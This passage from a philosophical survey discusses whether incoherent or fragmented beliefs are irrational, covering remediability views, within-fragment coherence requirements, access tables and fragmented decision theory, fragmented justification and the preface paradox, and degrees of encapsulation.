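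John Brunero gives processes a different role, in an account that Fullhart and Martinez discuss. Brunero starts from the idea that a belief's job is to represent things correctly, so beliefs are incoherent when they cannot all do so. This leaves out people who believe p, and that if p then q, but have no belief about q, since all their beliefs may be true. Brunero therefore suggests that the mechanism that forms beliefs, rather than any single belief, aims at the truth. Fullhart and Martinez object that incoherence never stops such a mechanism from doing its job, but only gives it more work to do. They suggest amending the account so that attitudes are coherent if the mechanisms behind them could all achieve their aims without further work or revision.

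On this repaired condition, the agent with two stores is incoherent because at least one of its beliefs needs revision, even though its mechanisms cannot make the revision. A defender of the remediability view can therefore say that an agent is incoherent if its beliefs need revision, and that the incoherence is irrational only if its mechanisms can make the revision. Fullhart and Martinez think it better to leave the mechanisms out and define coherence by the attitudes alone.

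### Irrationality as personal criticism

The third support is the claim, which Lee calls Personal Criticizability, that anyone who is irrational is open to personal criticism. Someone who goes to the wrong address because the invitation had a misprint has made a mistake, but it does not reflect badly on them. Calling them irrational would be harsher than saying they made a mistake.

Lee cites several philosophers who understand "irrational" this way. Michael Ridge writes that to call people irrational is normally to insult or at least criticize them. Benjamin Kiesewetter observes that people called irrational feel criticized and don't just conclude that they fell short of some standard. Kiesewetter credits the point to Nadeem Hussain, who often argues with friends about whether their attitudes to God are irrational. Hussain imagines telling them that they are irrational but there is nothing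 wrong with that. The friends could fairly reply that Hussain should then stop calling them irrational.

This claim would also explain why many philosophers think that rationality cannot demand too much. People are not open to criticism for failing to believe everything that follows from their beliefs, because nobody's memory could hold it all. If irrational people are always open to criticism, and people are open to criticism only for what others could legitimately expect them to avoid, then incoherence that no available reasoning could remove is not irrational, as the remediability view holds.

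Defenders of the whole-agent requirement can reject the first premise, for example by using the earlier comparison with the slow watch. They can also cite Derek Parfit, who reserves words such as "stupid" and "crazy" for harsh criticism and uses "less than fully rational" for milder criticism. People seem to make both kinds of criticism in ordinary speech.

### Lee's argument about stored beliefs

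Lee uses the link with criticism to argue for a striking conclusion, that requirements of coherence apply only when all the relevant beliefs are activated. In Lee's sense, a belief can be activated without the person being conscious of it. The argument concerns combinations in which at least one belief is merely stored:

1. If a requirement of coherence applies to such combinations, then anyone who has a combination that the requirement forbids is irrational.
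2. Anyone who is irrational is open to personal criticism.
3. So if the requirement applies to such combinations, anyone who has a forbidden one is open to personal criticism.
4. But a person can have a forbidden combination without being open to personal criticism.

It follows that the requirement does not apply to combinations that include stored beliefs.

The first premise reflects the usual idea that coherence requirements are strict, so that breaking one is always irrational, no matter who does it. Lee assumes the second premise, Personal Criticizability, without proving it. The third follows from the first two. Lee argues mainly for the fourth, using a series of examples.

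In the Party case, you learn on Monday that there will be a party on Saturday and that Jane hates going out in the rain. You come to believe that if it rains on Saturday, Jane will not come. A few days later you hear that rain is forecast for Saturday, and you believe it, but you are in the middle of an important conversation with your partner. You do not think about Jane, so you do not conclude that she will not come.

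The Neighbor case is closer to that of the agent with two stores, because it involves a contradiction. You have strong evidence that Xiao lives in Apartment 502, and you would say so if you heard the name "Xiao", but if someone asked you who lives in 502, no name would come to mind. While you are carefully reading a document about your lease, the apartment manager mentions that the person in 502 is not Xiao. You nod and read on. Now you would judge that Xiao lives in 502 if you heard the name, but that Xiao does not if you heard the apartment number.

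Lee thinks that you are not open to criticism in either case, and supports this with a third case, Headphones. You are listening to loud music through headphones in an apartment beside a usually quiet lake. A child is drowning in the lake and screaming for help. You have normal hearing and would notice the screams if you took the headphones off, but you hear only a faint noise. Even if you have a duty to notice people screaming nearby, nobody could legitimately expect you to notice this child. Similarly, you have the capacity to work out that Jane will not come, or to notice the contradiction about Xiao, but the conversation or the lease makes that capacity very hard to use.

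One might reply that you are still open to a little criticism. Lee answers that even slight criticism requires a failure that belongs to you as an agent because it reflects your choices, your values or a character trait such as negligence. Being busy with a lease reflects none of these. Another reply is that people have mechanisms that update their beliefs without attention, and perhaps yours should have worked. Lee agrees that such mechanisms exist, but compares their failure to catching flu because your immune system suddenly fails, which does not reflect badly on you. Lee also agrees that your state of mind is less than ideal, but so is that of a student who knows an answer and forgets it during a test out of nerves.

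The examples are persuasive about a few busy minutes, but less so about the time afterwards. If you were no longer wearing the headphones, and had plenty of idle evenings and several conversations about who lived in the building over the following month, it would be harder to say that nobody could expect you to notice the incoherence.

This suggests where a defender of the remediability view should disagree with Lee. The fourth premise is only that some people with clashing stored beliefs are beyond criticism. It defeats a requirement that covers all such beliefs, but not one that covers only the clashes an agent could reasonably be expected to find and remove. This narrower requirement can be just as strict, because breaking it would be irrational always and for everyone. The people in Party and Neighbor would not have broken it yet.

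### Entrenched division

An obvious objection to the remediability view is that it lets agents escape a charge of irrationality by being badly divided. Suppose that, before Lewis noticed the problem with his map of Princeton, a brain injury had made it impossible for him ever to think of the street and the railway together. On this view, he would be open to a charge of irrationality the day before the injury but not the day after, even though his beliefs would be the same and his situation worse.

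A defender of this view can criticize an agent for creating their own barrier to reasoning. Someone who avoids a subject until they can no longer think about it was irrational while they could still have stopped, even if they cannot be criticized now. Lee's remarks are compatible with this, since part of the reason for excusing the person in Neighbor is that they did not cause their own difficulty.

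That does not help with the injury, which Lewis did not choose. Here the defender has to say that someone can gain an excuse without getting better, or lose one without getting worse. A driver who goes blind is no longer open to criticism for failing to read road signs, but has not become better at reading them. The comparison is a good one, but it implies that Lewis is worse off by some standard after the injury, and a supporter of the whole-agent requirement will say that this standard is coherence.

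### How much time the agent has

The principle refers to reasoning available "at that time", which is hard to interpret because reasoning takes time. If the reasoning had to finish in the same instant, it could not remove any incoherence, so nobody's incoherence would be irrational. If it could take as long as necessary, a mathematician who lived for ever would be irrational for incoherence that takes the trillion-line proof to remove. The view needs a time limit between these two extremes.

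The encyclopedia describes a related difficulty for requirements that apply over time. How long people may reasonably take to adjust to new information seems to depend on the circumstances and the person, so it is doubtful that any general rule could set the limit. In Lee's example of a double booking, you plan to attend a seminar in London on 23 February. While preparing a talk, you hear that there will be a strike on the Underground that day, and you form an intention not to be in London, without remembering the seminar. An hour later, with the talk still unfinished, you have a good excuse for still having both intentions. By 22 February, after weeks in which you could have looked at your calendar, the excuse is much weaker.

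A deadline can also bring back the narrow scope that many philosophers wanted to avoid. Suppose an agent is required either not to believe p at noon or not to believe not-p at one o'clock. An agent who believed p at noon cannot change that later, so they can comply only by not believing not-p at one o'clock, even if the evidence favours not-p. The encyclopedia's example is a requirement on beliefs and intentions, but the same problem arises for contradictory beliefs.

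A different wording avoids this. Rationality could require the agent not to hold both beliefs for the whole hour. An agent who starts with both can comply by dropping either one before the hour ends. Philosophers disagree about whether requirements over time can generally be neutral in this way, but this wording seems to work for contradictory beliefs.

The time allowed for removing incoherence by reasoning remains vague. That may not matter much, because "reasonable time" is also vague in ordinary life, and people still agree about many cases. But the view does imply that a slow thinker has an excuse for longer than a quick one with the same beliefs.

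### When only one belief can move

The stick raises a more serious problem. While looking at it, the viewer cannot give up the belief that it is bent but could, in principle, give up the belief that it is straight. Doing so would take some poor reasoning, perhaps a decision to trust one's eyes over physics, but the resulting beliefs would be coherent. The principle excuses incoherence only when no available reasoning could lead to a coherent set of beliefs. Read literally, it does not excuse the viewer, even though the only way to become coherent would be to give up the better-supported belief.

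Setiya's argument about attitudes that an agent cannot alter makes this worse. If it is right, and the viewer has a reason not to hold both beliefs, then the viewer has a reason to stop believing that the stick is straight, because that is the only way left to avoid holding both. In the encyclopedia's more alarming example, Ava believes that she ought to extinguish all human life. If she cannot give up this belief, she can make her intentions match it only by intending to extinguish all human life, so she seems to have a reason to intend this.

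Defenders of the remediability view can use this argument to support their own position. Bratman replies to Setiya that the reason to be coherent, which he traces to the value of governing oneself, no longer applies when a person cannot change the attitudes in question. This is the remediability view applied to reasons. Brunero and Kiesewetter have both challenged the reply. The reply also does not answer a related argument from Joseph Raz, who holds that people have some reason to take any step that helps them do what they have reason to do, whether or not the step is necessary. By that principle, even Lewis, who could give up any of his three beliefs, would have some reason to give up the best supported of them. Raz's principle is more controversial than Setiya's, which covers only necessary steps, and several philosophers reject Raz's, at least as a general rule.

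Whatever the right reply to Setiya and Raz, the remediability principle needs an amendment to handle the stick case. One option is to excuse an agent unless they could give up each of the clashing beliefs. This excuses the viewer, but also too many other people. Suppose someone cannot doubt that they have a brother but also believes, because of a silly joke, that they are an only child. They could easily drop the second belief and ought to, and their inability to drop the first does not excuse them.

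A better amendment is to count only repairs that the agent's evidence supports. The person with a brother then has no excuse, because they can make the right repair by reasoning, while the viewer of the stick is excused because reasoning can make only the wrong one. But the amendment makes structural rationality depend on substantive rationality. An observer would have to know which belief the evidence favours to judge whether a contradiction is irrational, and structural judgements were supposed not to need that information.

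### A requirement nobody can violate

Lee's version of the view faces a different objection, which is that it implies nobody ever violates a requirement of coherence. Lee argues that these requirements apply only to activated beliefs, and that activated beliefs always satisfy them. Lee accepts the implication and takes the "requirements" to be descriptions of how beliefs and intentions work.

Lee argues for the second step with imaginary conversations. Suppose you ask someone whether God exists, and they say they believe both that God exists and that God does not. You ask whether the first belief rules out the second. They agree that it does, but insist that they hold both. If they are sincere, you would doubt that they believe both. If they said instead that they were assuming both for the sake of argument, you would have no trouble understanding them. Lee concludes that the speaker does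 not count as having both beliefs. On Lee's view, the problem is not that the beliefs would be bad ones to have, because people can understand bad attitudes, such as an intention to torture the innocent.

The encyclopedia calls this position "impossibilist skepticism". It combines Lee's claim with a premise associated with Christine Korsgaard, that something is a genuine requirement only if people can violate it. Critics will take the conclusion as a sign that an earlier step in the argument is wrong, since contradictory beliefs are supposed to be the standard example of irrationality. Lee replies that most everyday charges of irrationality can still be true. People believe things against their evidence, abandon plans at random, and stop thinking too early, all of which are failures other than incoherence.

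Two of the cases challenge Lee's claim about activated beliefs. If the look of the stick produces a real belief that guides the viewer's hand, the viewer uses that belief while consciously believing that the stick is straight. Lee would have to deny that the look produces a belief. Stalnaker's chess player makes expert moves while giving classmates terrible advice, and so seems to use two conflicting bodies of belief at once. Lee could answer that the claim applies only to beliefs that bear on a single question the person is considering, which fits the imaginary conversations. But then the claim covers less than "activated" suggests, and two beliefs could conflict while both are in use.

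The mathematician's case does not raise this difficulty, because Lee discusses only local requirements, such as the one against believing both p and not-p, and the mathematician has no such pair of beliefs. Lee doubts that any stronger consistency requirement, covering larger sets of beliefs, is always irrational to break.

### Between always binding and never violated

A more complicated version of the remediability view survives these objections. It says that clashing beliefs are irrational only if the agent has had a reasonable time in which it could be expected to find the clash by reasoning and resolve it in a way that its evidence supports. Unlike Broome's requirement, this one does not bind agents who have no means of complying. People also violate it often, which is not true of Lee's.

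Fabian breaks the requirement whenever he turns up the stereo, because only his own preference keeps him from thinking about the evidence. Lewis may have been blameless during one train journey, but probably not over years of living in Princeton, if he often had occasion to picture the street and the railway together. The viewer of the stick, the mathematician and the agent with two stores do not break the requirement. If an engineer later gave the agent a way to read both stores, it would be excused only for the time it needed to compare them.

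A drawback of this version is that nobody can tell from the beliefs alone whether the agent is irrational. One must also know how the agent's mind is organised, how much time it has had and what its evidence is. A philosopher who thinks the defining feature of structural rationality is that it doesn't depend on such facts will say that this version describes when to criticize an agent for incoherence, and that the incoherence is a structural fault whether or not reasoning can remove it.

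Lee could object that when you leave the double booking unresolved for weeks, the fault lies in your failure to check the calendar, not in the pair of intentions. Lee allows that people can violate requirements on how they reason over time, including when to start. The two descriptions usually lead to the same criticism, but they differ if you forget about the seminar before the day arrives. Your intentions then no longer clash, so on the surviving version of the remediability view the irrationality ends. On Lee's description, the lapse did not depend on the clash lasting, so you are still just as open to criticism for those weeks.

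## The view that coherence is required only within each fragment

Lewis could have noticed the conflict in his beliefs about Princeton on any walk to the station, so on the remediability view, his failure to notice it for years might count against him. The within-fragment requirement is more lenient because it applies only to beliefs in the same fragment, and whichever picture of the town Lewis was using at a given time was coherent.

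The idea goes back to Lewis and Stalnaker. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) quote a 1984 remark by Stalnaker. He wrote that a person could act rationally every time without relying on the same picture of the world every time, as long as a coherent picture guides each action.

Stalnaker's remark is about actions, and a supporter of the whole-agent requirement could accept it, because a person might do the sensible thing on every occasion and still have an irrational set of beliefs. The within-fragment requirement follows only with the further premise that beliefs exist to guide thought and action. Given that premise, a person who draws on a coherent body of beliefs every time can't be criticized as irrational.

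### Why one set of possible worlds is not enough

Lewis and Stalnaker represented beliefs with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. On the simplest version, a person's belief state is the set of worlds that could be the actual one, given what the person believes. The person believes a proposition if it is true in every world in the set. Someone who comes to believe that Nassau Street runs east–west thereby rules out every world where it does not.

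Inconsistent beliefs do not fit this model. The street cannot run east–west and the railway north–south while the two are parallel, so the set of worlds that fit all three beliefs is empty. Every proposition is trivially true in all the worlds of an empty set, so the model would imply that Lewis believed everything, including that Princeton is on the moon.

One could add impossible worlds, in which some contradictions are true. But as Egan points out, Lewis did not behave like someone who believed in an impossible Princeton. Schwarz similarly objects to using impossible worlds to represent a chess player who overlooks an easy checkmate, because it is hard to say which impossible situation the player took to be possible. Perhaps it was one where the opponent's bishop could not move, but no answer looks plausible. Schwarz thinks the player has the relevant information but fails to access it.

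Egan instead represents Lewis with two sets of worlds. The street and the railway both run east–west in every world of the first set and north–south in every world of the second. They are parallel in all the worlds of both sets, which is why Lewis acted on that belief everywhere.

The two sets alone do not fully describe Lewis. Someone else could have the same two sets but use the first on the train and the second on Nassau Street, and would then point in different directions from Lewis. Egan therefore pairs each set with the circumstances in which it guides behaviour. Even this may be too simple. Stalnaker's chess player uses two fragments at the same time, so the pairing has to include the kind of behaviour as well as the circumstances.

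A full model would also specify which evidence changes each fragment. If every new piece of evidence changed every fragment, the fragments would grow more alike, and it would be hard to explain how anyone became divided in the first place. Egan's friend in the power cut seems to have updated a fragment about the television but not one about the computer.

These models make the within-fragment requirement very easy to meet. If a fragment is just a set containing at least one possible world, it cannot contain a contradiction, so nobody could violate the requirement. Lee's version of the remediability view faced the same objection. The requirement can rule anything out only if something other than consistency determines where one fragment ends and the next begins.

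### A decision theory for divided believers

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a man called Jack who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he struggles and cannot say. He could deliver a letter addressed to her, but he could not call her name through her door.

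Elga and Rayo represent Jack with an access table. Each row lists a choice condition, a type of situation in which he has to act, and the information he can use in it. In the full theory, each row contains a credence function, which assigns a credence to every proposition. Suppose Jack is almost sure of the flat when he hears the name, but spreads his credence evenly over twenty names when he hears the flat number.

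| Choice condition | Jack's credence that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
|---|---|
| He hears the name and has to give the flat | 0.95 |
| He hears the flat and has to give the name | 0.05 |

Now suppose that Jack wins £10 for a correct answer, loses £5 for a wrong one, and may decline to answer. When he hears the name, the expected value of answering is 0.95 × £10 − 0.05 × £5, or £9.25, so he should answer. When he hears the flat number, guessing any one name has an expected value of 0.05 × £10 − 0.95 × £5, or −£4.25, so he should decline.

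In general, an agent in choice condition c should maximize expected utility using the credence function for c. Elga and Rayo call this the Fragmented Choice Rule. For an agent whose table has only one row, it is the ordinary rule of decision theory. A single credence could not explain Jack's behaviour. Answering is worthwhile only if his credence is above one third, so with one credence he would answer both questions or neither.

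Jack merely lacks information in one of the two conditions. Elga and Rayo also describe a witness with conflicting information, who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat, beardless face. A second witness does the reverse. An access table shows the difference between the two witnesses, which is lost if we say only that each believes both that the culprit has a beard and that he does not.

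The theory also has to say how much logic a rational agent must know. Standard decision theory requires certainty about every logical truth, which is too much to ask. One might try to require only that an agent's credences respect obvious entailments. Write q(A) for the agent's credence in sentence A. If A obviously entails B, then q(A) should be no higher than q(B). But take a proof in which each line obviously entails the next:

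q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

It follows that q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), however long the proof is. An agent with a single credence function that respects every obvious step must therefore respect the unobvious result too. This would be a problem for the mathematician, since each of the trillion lines might follow obviously from earlier ones.

Elga and Rayo avoid this by spreading the agent's logical knowledge across the rows of the table. In each condition, the agent has to respect only the logical connections among the sentences that are salient, meaning those the agent is attending to. If A and B are both salient in condition c, the credences for c must satisfy these rules:

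- P(not A) = 1 − P(A)
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)
- P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B)

The local coherence assumption requires beliefs to be coherent only within each fragment. Someone thinking about whether it is sunny and whether it is windy must not consider "sunny and windy" more likely than "sunny". But the assumption does not require them to understand a long formula at a glance.

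Sinan Dogramaci pointed out to Elga and Rayo that even local coherence can be too strict a requirement. Suppose a poker player knows that the next card has a 4/52 chance of being an ace, a 13/52 chance of being a heart and a 1/52 chance of being both. The second rule requires the player's credence that the card is an ace or a heart to be exactly 16/52, but many people would not call a player irrational for having a slightly different credence. Elga and Rayo accept the point and treat the assumption of local coherence as a simplification.

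Agents can extend their logical knowledge by thinking. In one of Elga and Rayo's examples, Professor Moriarty offers John Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about sun and wind is true. The sentence is a contradiction, because its first part is equivalent to saying that it is sunny and the rest to saying that it is windy but not sunny. Watson doesn't see this, and if his credence in the sentence is above 0.05, the bet looks good to him. But he can choose to think about the sentence. As he attends to each part, he learns how it works, which updates every row of his table. By the end his credence is 0, and he declines the bet.

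The Fragmented Choice Rule also applies to the decision to think, so Watson should keep thinking as long as he expects it to be worth the effort. This gives an agent a practical reason to connect its fragments. The reason is stronger when more is at stake, and it may be too weak to matter for an idle question.

Egan's *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021) objects that requiring new information to reach every row is very demanding. Watson needs the information only in the row where he decides about the bet. Egan suggests that an agent might instead do better the more widely an update spreads, without failing whenever it does not reach every row. Elga and Rayo say that a more general model would probably let some rows miss an update.

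### Beliefs as answers to questions

The fragments described so far differ in which possibilities they rule out. Yalcin (2018), in *Belief As Question-Sensitive*, adds that fragments can also divide up the possibilities in different ways. On Yalcin's account, people believe things relative to questions. A question sorts the possibilities into groups, one for each complete answer, and having a belief on the question means ruling out some of those groups.

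This fits Jack's case well. The question "Where does Beatrice Ogden live?" groups the worlds by which flat she lives in, and "Who lives in 23-H?" groups them by who lives in that flat. If everyone lives alone in one flat, the two questions share one group, the worlds where Beatrice lives in 23-H. Jack has ruled out every other answer to the first question, but not to the second. So relative to the first question, but not the second, he believes that Beatrice lives in 23-H.

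Yalcin's account also explains why a person can reasonably fail to see a consequence of their beliefs. Seeing it may require finer distinctions between possibilities, which take effort to represent. Ten independent yes-or-no distinctions divide the possibilities into 1,024 groups. Someone who has never needed to ask a question may therefore do well not to distinguish possibilities by its answers.

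The account needs some limits if it is also to distinguish rational beliefs from irrational ones. A man with a delusion may insist that an impostor has replaced his wife and yet never call the police to look for her. Even if he has an answer to one question that he does not apply to another, and each answer is coherent by itself, it would be odd to conclude that he is rational. Möller Kalpak investigates how far Yalcin's account can treat delusions as beliefs, and aims to take first steps towards constraints on when fragmented, question-sensitive beliefs are rational.

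### Separate but reachable

The agent with two stores is excused on both the remediability view and the within-fragment view. On the first, this is because it can never bring its beliefs together. On the second, it is because the beliefs are in separate stores, so the agent would be excused even if it could bring them together whenever it liked.

Lewis's three beliefs were in separate fragments in this way. Once he considered them together, they formed one fragment, so the requirement of coherence within a fragment applied to them. According to Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, Lewis held that a person who becomes aware of such an inconsistency will fix it. The requirement therefore applies to what people do after they notice a conflict, and gives them no reason to look for one.

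This view may seem to excuse Fabian, who keeps his awkward thoughts about women in a separate fragment by turning up the stereo. A defender can reply that Fabian's belief in his own charm goes against his evidence, so it is substantively irrational whichever fragment it is in. This reply doesn't work for someone who has good evidence for each of two conflicting beliefs and takes care never to compare them. In that case, the defender has to say that the fault lies in how the person manages their thinking, and that the incoherence is only a symptom of it.

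The mathematician's case poses the opposite problem, because the axioms and the conjecture can be in a single fragment. If full logical consistency is required within each fragment, the mathematician is irrational, whereas on the remediability view the mathematician is not. Local coherence is a more lenient requirement, because the conflict emerges only through lines of proof that the mathematician has never attended to.

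Johnston argues that inconsistency can be rational even within a single stretch of reasoning. One of Johnston's examples, from Berislav Marušić, is a smoker who has resolved to quit for the fourth time. Judging by past attempts, the smoker will smoke again. But the smoker also decides whether to smoke, and from that point of view can believe that this attempt will succeed. Johnston thinks people in such situations need both ways of thinking. If they only predict their own behaviour, they may lose their sense of control over it, and if they ignore their record, they may become overconfident and fail.

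If the smoker uses both beliefs to decide whether to keep cigarettes in the house, they are hard to assign to separate fragments, and the within-fragment requirement then forbids a combination that Johnston considers rational. A defender could answer that the smoker only believes that a relapse is likely, and intends to avoid one. Those attitudes do not contradict each other.

Egan also raises the possibility that division itself can be rational. Someone with an unreliable way of forming beliefs may do well to keep its results from spreading to other fragments. If the evidence supports p, an agent who believes p in one fragment and suspends judgement in another responds to the evidence better than a unified agent who believes not-p. So unity is not always an improvement, though an agent who believed p throughout would do better than either.

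### Can norms apply across fragments?

Bendaña (2024), in *Fragmentation and Some Applications*, argues that anyone who believes in norms of rationality faces a dilemma, because those norms cannot be both impersonal and interfragmentary. An interfragmentary norm applies to beliefs in different fragments. An impersonal norm, on the natural reading, applies in the same way to every thinker. Bendaña argues that impersonal norms have to be fragmented themselves, but also finds some interfragmentary norms compelling.

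Lewis would have had more reason to compare his beliefs about the street and the railway as a resident who gave directions every week than as a visitor leaving in an hour. A norm for when to compare beliefs would therefore have to refer to the person's circumstances and purposes. Otherwise it would seem to demand that everyone compare everything, which nobody could do.

Giving up impersonal norms leads towards the remediability view, which ties what an agent must do to its abilities and opportunities. Giving up interfragmentary norms leads to the within-fragment view. Bendaña makes explicit the drawback that, on this view, it could never be irrational for beliefs to be fragmented, however inconsistent the fragments or idealized the agent. An agent with unlimited time and memory could know that two of its fragments contradict each other, leave them as they are, and still be perfectly rational.

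Broome would reject the dilemma. He applies the rule against believing both p and not-p to the whole person, and the rule is the same for everyone. It is a standard for a state of mind and gives no instructions for reaching that state, so it does not require anyone to compare all their beliefs. The dilemma therefore has most force against people who want norms of rationality to guide thinkers.

### Justification relative to a fragment

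According to Egan and to Elga and Rayo, a divided agent cannot use all of its information at once. One could still say that the agent's total evidence supports one answer and that a fragment with a different answer is mistaken. Pillin (2026), in *Fragmented Justification*, makes the stronger claim that the same evidence can justify a proposition relative to one fragment but not relative to another. Pillin distinguishes fragments by the agent's circumstances, including the information it can access, its perspective, its focus and its practical goals.

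In Pillin's first model, each fragment ranks possible worlds from more to less plausible. In such models, evidence usually justifies a proposition if the proposition is true in all the most plausible worlds where the evidence holds. A wet pavement may justify the belief that it has rained if the most plausible worlds with wet pavements are rainy ones. The same evidence does not support that conclusion in a fragment that ranks worlds where street cleaners wet the pavement just as highly.

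Pillin applies this to the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965. The author of a long book has good grounds for every claim in it. In the preface, the author admits that the book must contain at least one mistake, also with good grounds, since long books nearly always do. The author seems rational, yet these beliefs are inconsistent, because the claims cannot all be true if one of them is false.

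Some arithmetic makes the admission look even more reasonable. Suppose the book contains 300 claims, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The author should be very confident of each claim and also very confident that at least one is false.

Pillin's preface says that the dissertation will contain an error and that Pillin justifiably believes every claim in it. Pillin writes that these statements do not conflict, because the justification for them is fragmented. On Pillin's solution, the evidence justifies the claims relative to one fragment and the admission of error relative to another.

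This describes an author well if she thinks about the subject while writing the chapters and about human fallibility while writing the preface. It is less convincing for an author who looks at the finished book and thinks, "I stand by every one of these claims, and one of them is wrong." That author has considered everything together and still seems reasonable. Someone who works only with credences can also describe the author without fragments, because a credence of 0.99 in each claim is coherent with a credence of 0.95 that the book contains a mistake. The paradox remains for those who think the author simply believes each claim, as most authors would say they do.

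Pillin's other main example, also published in the journal *Synthese* in 2025, is an expert in climate science who seems justified in believing an inconsistent set of propositions. Such a case might arise if an expert uses one model to predict average global temperatures and another to predict regional rainfall. Each model has the best record at its task, but the two make incompatible assumptions about clouds. If success at a task can justify a belief for the purposes of that task, the expert may be justified in believing each assumption while using the model that contains it.

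One could object that the expert need not believe either assumption, since scientists often use assumptions they know to be false. Pillin's account is most useful where the expert believes both and has no better model to replace them.

If justification is relative to fragments, the agent with two stores has a stronger defence than any considered so far. Critics can say that neither of its beliefs is based on all of its evidence. But on Pillin's account, each belief can be justified relative to its own store, and to say more, critics would need a standard of justification that applies to the whole agent.

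But Fabian might use the same defence, that his evidence justifies a flattering belief relative to his sports-car fragment. Pillin therefore adds precautionary norms, which govern when and how agents may fragment their beliefs. To exclude Fabian, they would have to distinguish a change of task or available information from a change made only to protect a belief. Pillin also discusses how agents should reunite their fragments when practical rationality calls for it. The climate expert might have to do so if a government wanted a single plan for both heat and floods.

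In Pillin's probabilistic version of the account, each ingredient of an agent's reasoning can vary between fragments or be the same in all of them. Which ingredients vary determines how far the account departs from ordinary views of evidence. If only background knowledge varies, two fragments may disagree simply because one lacks information. If the initial probabilities that an agent assigns before it has any evidence also vary, two fragments could have exactly the same information and still disagree about what it supports. Such a disagreement is much harder to defend as a response to limited access.

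### Norby's objection to fragments

All these versions of the view assume there are facts about which beliefs share a fragment. In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that fragments do not correspond to anything psychologically real. Norby's example is a man, Magellan, whose three beliefs about Apple Street and Banana Street are inconsistent in the same way as Lewis's about Princeton. Magellan has never had all three beliefs in mind at once.

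Norby doubts that the fragments could be any of the separate memory systems that psychologists distinguish. Which memories come to mind depends on how recently and how often a person has recalled them, and on cues in the surroundings. Someone who cannot remember the capital of Oregon, for example, may remember it when given the letters "Sal". A cue can also bring one belief to mind without another from the same memory system. Knowledge of animals seems to depend on a different system from knowledge of tools, but even within the system for animals, a picture of an octopus can bring to mind facts about octopuses and not facts about spiders. Suppose someone believes that octopuses have eight legs, that they are not arachnids, and that every eight-legged creature is an arachnid. This person could behave just like Magellan, although all three beliefs are in the system for animals.

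A philosopher might reply that fragments are only a way of modelling which beliefs people use when, but Norby answers that the model then explains nothing. It implies that a person who believes p will act as if p is true whenever the fragment containing p is active. But for a fragment to be active is just for the person to act as if the beliefs in it are true, so the supposed law is only that people act as if p is true when they act as if p is true. Adding the actual conditions under which people recall things could make the law informative, but then those conditions alone would explain the behaviour.

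Norby also considers a weaker claim, that a person who believes p will act as if p is true in some circumstances. This claim doesn't distinguish belief from mere acceptance. If a friend complains that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat, you might go along with the description and act as if the tooth were gold for the length of the conversation, even though you know it isn't.

Elga and Rayo answer the charge of triviality by saying that the conditions in an access table should be detailed enough to capture what a person will do but broad enough to reveal a pattern. Jack's table meets this test. It covers letters, doorbells and any other situation in which he has to identify a flat from a name or a name from a flat. Elga and Rayo remain neutral about what in the brain produces the pattern, just as ordinary decision theory is neutral about what produces a credence.

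This is a good defence of access tables as descriptions, but it is not enough to support the within-fragment requirement. Elga and Rayo mention that one could treat an access table as a useful model, with no fact about which table an agent really has. If so, there may be no fact about whether two clashing beliefs share a fragment, and so no fact about whether the agent is irrational. A theorist could also put any two clashing beliefs in different rows, so that nobody would ever violate the requirement. Egan agrees that there must be principled limits on how finely to divide a person's beliefs, and calls the search for them urgent.

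Joseph Bendaña and Eric Mandelbaum look for these limits in the structure of human memory. If fragments are real parts of the mind, they might contain contradictions for the within-fragment requirement to forbid, but it might then forbid contradictions that should be excused. The person with the octopus beliefs may never think of all three together, even though one memory system stores them. Lewis was excused because he never used his clashing beliefs together, and that reason applies here too. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, a chapter in the same collection as theirs, describes the choice as a dilemma in which fragments threaten to be "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted".

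## The view that isolation reduces irrationality without removing it

Encapsulation comes in degrees. Lewis could connect his two pictures of Princeton with a moment's thought, an anxious person may need months of therapy before good news has any effect on their feelings, and no amount of thinking makes the stick in water look straight. The within-fragment requirement, however, needs sharp boundaries, because two clashing beliefs either share a fragment or do not. Jenkin argues that irrationality varies with the degree of encapsulation. If a barrier stops a belief from responding to what the agent knows, the belief is still irrational, but a stronger barrier makes it less irrational.

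### Three views about reasons

Jenkin discusses responsiveness to reasons, which is a matter of substantive rationality, not coherence. Jenkin requires a belief to respond to all the relevant reasons the agent has. A reason is relevant if it bears on whether the belief is true. For example, the fact that France borders Switzerland is relevant to whether one can drive from Paris to Bern, but not to whether cheddar is a cheese. An agent has a reason if they can use it somewhere in their thought or action, even if the part of the mind that forms the belief cannot use it.

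Suppose you know a friend is frowning because of a headache. But when you glance over, you automatically believe the friend is angry, because the system that reads emotions from faces cannot use what you know about the headache. Jenkin calls this an encapsulated failure and compares three views of it.

According to Lenience, the belief is exempt from the requirement because nobody chooses how their mind is divided, "ought" may imply "can", and a belief that ignores a person's reasons may not really be their own. According to Austerity, the barrier makes no difference. The structure of a mind is part of who a person is rather than an outside force acting on them, so a failure it causes is as irrational as one caused by laziness or pride. Jenkin's own view, Architectural Sensitivity, is that the requirement applies, but the more encapsulated the system that produced the belief, the less irrational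 the failure. Jenkin notes that Lenience resembles the within-fragment requirement and Austerity resembles the whole-agent requirement.

### The chess players

Lewis seems irrational even though his beliefs were fragmented, which counts against Lenience. But his fragments were easy to bring together, so Jenkin also needs an example in which they are harder to bring together, and uses one about how chess players see the board.

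In castling, a player moves the king and a rook in a single turn. After years of practice, a chess master can see that castling is available without working it out. The master's belief is automatic, but it seems rational. According to Jenkin, this is because the master's knowledge of the rules has gradually changed how their visual system groups the pieces. A beginner might see the same move by luck. The beginner's belief would be just as coherent but less rational, because it would not be a response to reasons.

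One might object that the master does more than rationality requires. Jenkin replies with the case of an amateur who can explain the rules and has played long enough that most people's vision would have adapted. The amateur doesn't see that castling is possible, automatically believes that it isn't, and makes a different move. Jenkin finds this belief irrational. A complete beginner who missed the move would not be irrational, because a beginner has no knowledge of the rules to ignore.

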